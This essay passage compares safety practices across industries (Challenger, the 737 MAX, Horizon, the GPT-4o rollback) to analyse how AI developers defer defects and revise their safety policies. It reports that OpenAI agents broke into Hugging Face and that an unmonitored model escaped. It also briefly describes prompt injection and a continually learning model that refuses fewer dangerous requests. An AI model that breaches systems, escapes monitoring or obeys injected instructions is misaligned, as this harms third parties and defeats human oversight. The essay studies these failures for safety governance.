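Outside assessors may eventually be able to test such claims. In September Altman pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, examining, among other things, whether training has encouraged models to work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if they did.

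Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praised the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of what Altman had promised.

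The rule about employees' statements matters most for questions like why on-call staff let the evaluation continue, which is left over from June. Transcripts can show what the agents did, but an assessor would probably have to ask the staff for their reasons.

No assessor can remove the competitive pressure that led Anthropic to change its policy. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a shared body for safety standards by early 2027. According to an AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has also proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before building more capable AI. The first check would measure how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't set the threshold or explain how a developer would pass.

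## When a comparison between industries holds

AI developers are borrowing safety cases from aviation and nuclear power, and their critics accident theory from NASA. A lesson from one industry can mislead people in another if mistakes in the second industry come to light more slowly or do irreparable damage. These two factors, feedback delay and reversibility, cover most of the difference, but each has parts that can vary separately.

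### Speed, validity and attribution

Feedback can be described by its speed, validity and attribution. Speed is how soon after deployment a signal arrives. Validity is whether the signal measures the defect rather than something else, and attribution is whether someone can trace a harm to the defect that caused it.

Plentiful data can still have low validity. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning system that helped decide which patients in the United States should receive extra care. The system used the cost of treatment to measure how ill each patient was. Black patients with the same conditions had far less spent on them, so the system underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but missed it because of the measure they chose.

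A safe landing was a similarly poor measure of how well the shuttle's booster seals worked. Vaughan explained to Hond (2025), in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that engineers had no live readings from the seals and could learn nothing until the shuttle returned. Their repairs then appeared to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

Fast feedback that is a poor measure of what matters can be worse than no feedback, because it reassures people. OpenAI had user ratings of the GPT-4o update before launch, but they were misleadingly positive.

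Attribution failed almost completely at the Post Office, where a shortfall caused by software looked the same as one caused by theft. It failed only in part at OpenAI, which traced its model's flattery to an update within days, but nobody knows how many people acted on the model's encouragement.

### System, exposure and harm

Correcting a system, ending people's exposure to it and undoing the harm it has done are separate kinds of reversal. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, which ended passengers' exposure. Boeing took until late 2020 to get corrected software into service, and the 346 deaths could not be undone. Microsoft had released a patch before the WannaCry attack, but anyone who had not installed it was still exposed.

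The table compares each of six cases with a release of open model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If a developer publishes them, anyone can run or alter a copy of the model. Nobody measured validity or attribution in these cases, so those entries are judgments.

| Release | Speed | Validity | Attribution | Undoing the system | Ending exposure | Undoing the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
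| Challenger, 1986 | 73 seconds, or nearly 5 years from the first shuttle flight | Poor: safe returns were reassuring | Good, after an inquiry | New joint by September 1988 | Impossible after lift-off | No: 7 deaths |
| Hubble, 1990 | 58 days | Good: it could not focus | Good: the faulty instrument survived | Repair in December 1993 | Nobody at risk | No: lost observing time |
| 737 MAX, 2017 | Over a year to the first crash | Poor: most flights never set off MCAS | Disputed until the second crash | New software by November 2020 | Grounding in March 2019 | No: 346 deaths |
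| HealthCare.gov, 2013 | 2 hours | Good: the site failed openly | Good for the login, slower for the faults behind it | Mostly, in 2 months | Users could come back later | Mostly, before the legal deadline |
| Horizon, 1999 | 20 years, in court | Poor: errors looked like theft | Poor | One fault at a time | Prosecutions went on until 2015 | No: prison and ruined lives |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | 3 days | Poor in ratings, good in public use | Good for the flattery, poor for its effects | Rollback in about 24 hours | Ended with the rollback | Not what users had already done |
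| Open model weights | Varies | Often poor: the developer sees little of the use | Poor once others alter copies | No recall of copies | Outside the developer's control | Depends on the use |

A system's industry is a poor guide to which other cases it resembles. NASA was responsible for both Challenger and Hubble, but Hubble has more in common with HealthCare.gov than with Challenger, because the telescope and the website both failed obviously and engineers could repair them. Horizon was accounting software, yet much of the harm it caused was as permanent as that of an air crash.

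Models with openly released weights are the hardest to recall. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that these models spread cheaply after release, whereas nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that people who retrain a model can remove its internal safeguards, although controls on an outside platform may survive. Publishing weights also lets independent researchers examine the model, and they may find defects that its developer missed. They can warn people about those defects, but neither they nor the developer can retrieve the copies.

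### One defect in two kinds of release

The deferral rule shows how much this matters. It compares the cost of waiting, *d × T*, with the expected cost of the defect, *p × [h × (t₁ + t₂) + L] + c*.

Suppose a developer knows that its new model sometimes gives harmful advice. Fixing this before release would take 10 days at $200,000 a day, so waiting costs $2 million. The defect has a 20 percent chance of doing harm, which would cost $500,000 a day plus an irreversible $1 million. Fixing it after release costs nothing extra. These figures are invented, but the two releases resemble the last two rows of the table.

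If the developer runs the model on its own servers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it might notice the harm after three days and restore the old version a day later. The expected loss is 0.2 × ($500,000 × 4 + $1 million), or $600,000, so deferring is cheaper.

If the developer publishes the weights, it can issue a corrected version after the same four days, but some people will keep using the old one. If a tenth of the daily harm continues for the rest of two years, the expected loss is 0.2 × ($500,000 × 4 + $50,000 × 726 + $1 million), or about $7.9 million, so waiting is much cheaper.

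A developer that keeps the model on its own servers should defer the fix unless the chance of harm is above about 67 percent. If it publishes the weights, the limit falls to about 5 percent. A reviewer who learned from years of hosted releases to tolerate a 20 percent chance would be badly wrong to accept it for a release with published weights.

Validity and attribution don't appear in the rule, but they affect *t₁*, the time it takes to recognise the harm. If the hosted developer watched only users' ratings and mistook flattery for satisfaction, the harm could continue for weeks. With these figures, waiting is the better choice if the harm lasts more than 18 days.

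### Whether fast updates make deferral safer

A developer that can correct its product within hours has good reason to defer findings that NASA should not have deferred. Fast updates reduce the harm from each mistake and also reveal which findings reviewers were wrong to accept. GPT-4o and HealthCare.gov support this argument. Hubble's repair took years, but the telescope then worked as intended, which supports the argument for slower corrections too. In all three cases, people could see that something was wrong.

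Frequent releases also produce a reassuring track record more quickly. The shuttle took nearly five years to complete the 24 flights before Challenger's last. A team that releases software every week could have 24 uneventful releases in less than six months and use them to argue for a looser standard.

The strength of the evidence from those 24 releases depends on the validity of the feedback. Suppose a defect does harm in one release out of ten. If the team always notices, the chance of 24 releases in a row with no harm noticed is only 8 percent, so such a record is evidence that the defect does harm less often than one release in ten. If the team notices the harm only one time in ten, that chance rises to 79 percent, and the record is very weak evidence.

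In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI model will read. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes Johann Rehberger's argument that companies already treat the absence of a successful attack as proof of security, then lower their guard or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". Neither writer counts how many companies do this. Attackers can choose when to strike, so a year without incident is weaker evidence of safety from attacks than of safety from random part failures.

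Harm can also occur before anyone detects it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about a week before the company connected them with the breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. The ability to stop a model in minutes is of little use until someone knows it needs to be stopped. Horizon and Challenger support the same objection, over a much longer and a much shorter period respectively.

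A system that delivers repairs quickly can also spread defects quickly. Kroll and colleagues describe a badly formatted update to a popular security tool that stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport networks and financial markets. They don't suggest that anyone had found the fault beforehand, so this isn't an example of deploying with a known fault.

These arguments are compatible, because quick updates limit the damage only from mistakes that people notice. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend releasing in stages and moving to the next stage only with positive evidence of safety. If a release expands by default until someone proves it is failing, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to stop it, as it did on the night before Challenger's launch. Barkett and colleagues also recommend separating the authority to halt a release from the authority to ship it.

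Future AI systems may be harder to test and reverse than present ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers currently freeze a model's weights before testing it, so users get the model the testers examined. A model that kept learning from its users would gradually become different from the one tested. For example, it might refuse fewer dangerous requests after learning that people who object to a refusal usually have a good reason for asking.

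Every part of feedback and reversibility would then be in doubt. The original tests would describe a model that no longer existed, and investigators would have to work out whether training or later learning had caused a harm. Developers can delete a harmful document that a model has looked up, but they have no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from its weights. Restoring an old copy would also discard anything useful the model had learned since. According to the article, learning of this kind had not yet arrived at scale in the most capable models.

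### Applying Vaughan's theory to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues make the most direct attempt to carry Vaughan's theory over to AI developers. They take four mechanisms from research on earlier disasters and argue that all four are present:

- Production pressure comes from competition between a few companies and from the rivalry between the United States and China. People who want to delay a release have to overcome the case for speed.
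- False assurance from prior success comes from good test scores and earlier releases without a catastrophe. Each uneventful release makes it harder to argue for a stricter standard for the next.
- Structural secrecy comes from separating safety staff, product staff and senior managers. Testers may record a problem without having the authority to change the outcome.
- Erosion of independent oversight comes from companies defining, running and enforcing their own evaluations. The necessary expertise also accumulates inside the companies, so outsiders find it hard to check their work.

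Some of this fits OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, in which one team saw agents reach the internet in May, but leaders still didn't understand the significance of such behaviour in July. The fourth mechanism is less one-sided than the list suggests, because OpenAI has since let outside evaluators work inside the company.

Barkett and colleagues claim that each mechanism appeared alone in the historical cases, whereas AI companies combine them. The history doesn't support such a sharp contrast. Vaughan found both production pressure and structural secrecy at NASA, and the 737 MAX involved commercial pressure and weak oversight. Their argument about the age of the organisations is stronger. NASA had mature procedures and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, while none of the leading AI companies is much more than a decade old.

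The paper acknowledges that it can show only that conditions at AI companies are consistent with normalisation of deviance, not that it is happening, because the full evidence becomes available only after a disaster. Safety researchers' resignations and weaker policies could also come from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. The paper also acknowledges that AI companies know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but it questions whether awareness is enough if the organisation stays the same.

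Barkett and colleagues admit that the theory comes from physical engineering, where an investigator can inspect a seal and measure the damage. With an AI model, it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning or just how the model works. They think this difference makes the danger greater, because people can't correct a problem they can't see. That may be true, but if similarities between AI and spaceflight support the theory and differences support it even more, the comparison can never count against it.

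### A test using policy revisions

Barkett and colleagues propose using AI companies' revisions to their published safety policies to distinguish learning from normalizing deviance. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and clarify or strengthen its limits. If it is normalizing deviance, its revisions should follow competitors' moves and make the wording more permissive.

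Much of the evidence comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compares 12 pairs of successive policies from seven developers, commitment by commitment. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Zhu also checked whether each company's own explanation would inform a reader of the changes, this time including new commitments. The explanations did not give the direction of 64 percent of the changes, and did not mention 30 percent at all.

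Companies also failed to identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened their commitments, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened them. Zhu points out that structural secrecy could explain why a company overlooks details, but not why the omissions tend to favour the company. He thinks the pattern better fits decoupling, in which the formal commitments an organisation shows outsiders differ from what it does. He does not claim that anyone deliberately hid the changes, since the people who write these summaries may simply be proud of what they added.

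One of Zhu's examples closely resembles loosening a technical limit. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had mentioned progress at twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Zhu's figures match one of the predictions for normalization, that wording becomes more permissive. They are not enough to confirm normalization, because he did not test whether revisions followed safety findings or competitors' moves. Claude models did the repeat coding, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied. No person other than Zhu checked the results independently. He also discussed the project with Barkett early on, so the two pieces of work are not entirely separate.

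A company may also weaken a commitment because of something it has learned. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that a company may discover that it set a limit badly, or may simplify its public policy while making its internal rules stricter. Outsiders can't distinguish these changes from a retreat unless the company explains them.

Under the timing test, Anthropic's revision of February 2026 fairly clearly matches what Barkett and colleagues would expect from normalization. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors", and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

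The revision can be defended, though. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on Anthropic's changes, says that the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. If so, Anthropic used an exception it had announced in advance, rather than letting a limit drift unnoticed. The company also explained its main decision openly, but Zhu found that its explanation did not fully identify 58 of the revision's 86 significant changes. One of these removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

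OpenAI's revisions to its safety rules have followed competition at one time and safety information at another, so a single label for the company would be misleading. In April 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, the company said it would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. In August 2026, citing the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability, it strengthened its safeguards and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), began rewriting the whole framework.

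Even the reason for the later change is less clear than it looks. A company representative told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If outsiders can't tell what prompted a revision when the company has just announced it, they will find it much harder to tell from the policy's text.

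Timing alone may also be very weak evidence in such a busy industry. If rivals released important models at random, once every three weeks on average, about three-quarters of all dates would fall within 30 days after a release. Most revisions would therefore come soon after a competitor's move even if the two were unrelated. Researchers would need to list the competitive events and safety findings before reading the revisions, then check whether revisions followed either kind of event more often than randomly chosen dates did.

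### Arguments over nuclear and aviation comparisons

Most people who compare AI with older technologies are interested in regulation rather than how one company handles a test result, but they disagree about many of the same differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons or nuclear power. Critics of the analogy object that AI is used throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and comes mainly from private companies. People also disagree about the dangers of AI far more than they did about those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

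Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match. It can supply concepts, show that an old policy would fail in the new setting, or make people take an ambitious proposal seriously. For example, researchers can learn from a comparison with uranium that inspectors could not track software in the same way. These uses are good reasons to study nuclear history, but none of them would justify copying the level of risk that a nuclear regulator accepts.

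Some of the works Hatz reviewed recommend a principle from nuclear safety that requires developers to show that certain risks are below a limit set in advance. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. Other industries can adopt the principle fairly easily, but they can't simply copy the limit, because it depends on what a failure would do and whether anyone could stop it.

Much of the argument is about whether failures can be reversed. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* compares the consequences of AI with those of nuclear technology and warns of "one-way doors", such as AI agents acting outside human control. Anyone who expects irreversible failures will want proof of safety beforehand. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* instead recommends resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the main approach to catastrophic risks.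 It argues that drastic measures would make matters much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, whose downsides included inequality. A 2024 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* also recommends norms for responsible behaviour over locking down AI development.

The two sides may be thinking of different releases. Relying on resilience is reasonable for a flattering chatbot that its developer can withdraw, but less so if a model whose weights have been published can help someone make a biological weapon. A single rule for all of AI would be too strict for the first case or too lax for the second.

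Comparisons with aviation often concern what happens after something goes wrong. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on liability rules for aviation software and nuclear energy, among other fields, to propose safety documentation for advanced AI. Barkett and colleagues want independent investigators like the NTSB and anonymous, no-fault reporting like the kind American pilots use.

An accident investigator needs an identifiable event and enough evidence to trace its cause. The Hugging Face breach offered both, since it had dates, a victim and many transcripts. A model that gives slightly worse advice to millions of people may never produce an event that anyone thinks to investigate. Aviation's methods would therefore work better for failures like the breach than for small harms spread across many people, which developers would need different ways to look for.

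Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so new that its developers must reinvent safety. They find similar organisational failings in nuclear power, spaceflight and finance. In one example, which resembles a deferred finding, staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test, found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

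The physical details of rubber seals are irrelevant to a bank, but a bank, like an organisation that uses such seals, can change how it measures a danger without removing it. Kroll and colleagues chose only disasters as cases, so they can't tell from these cases how often the same behaviour ends harmlessly.

A remedy that works in one industry may not transfer to another. A safety culture depends on an organisation's history and on who has power in it, though engineers sometimes treat it as something to install. For instance, experiments have found that appointing an official critic has little effect when colleagues regard the criticism as a formality.

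### Conditions for carrying a lesson over

An explanation of why people in one industry accept a known defect may apply to another industry if people there face the same incentives and receive information in the same way. A reviewer can check who gains from an early release, who has to prove what, and whether the people who decide see the original results or a summary. If these match, Vaughan's account of NASA is a reasonable source of questions to ask an AI company, but its explanation remains a hypothesis about that company until someone examines the records. The account would be much less relevant to a small team in which the same three people run the tests, read the results and decide on the release.

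Two industries must match more closely to support a conclusion about how much risk is acceptable. Feedback in both must also be about equally fast, valid and easy to trace to its cause, and people must be able to reverse the deployment, the exposure and the harm to a similar extent. These conditions apply to permissive and strict conclusions, so they rule out using HealthCare.gov's recovery to justify launching a crew with a known defect, as well as using Challenger to justify holding back a website until engineers have fixed every bug.

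When only one part differs, an organisation may be able to adjust for the difference. A developer that wants to treat an open-weight release like a hosted one could first run the model on its own servers for a few months, to get feedback while it can still withdraw the model. This would help with defects that ordinary use reveals, but less with dangers that appear only after other people have removed the safeguards.

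The conditions apply to a particular release, so a comparison can fail them even when both products come from the same company and industry. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing told regulators that software later notorious on the 737 MAX had already performed well on a military tanker, the KC-46. But the system on the MAX differed in important ways that nobody explained to its pilots. Because of those differences, the tanker's good record did not show that the system would perform well on the MAX.
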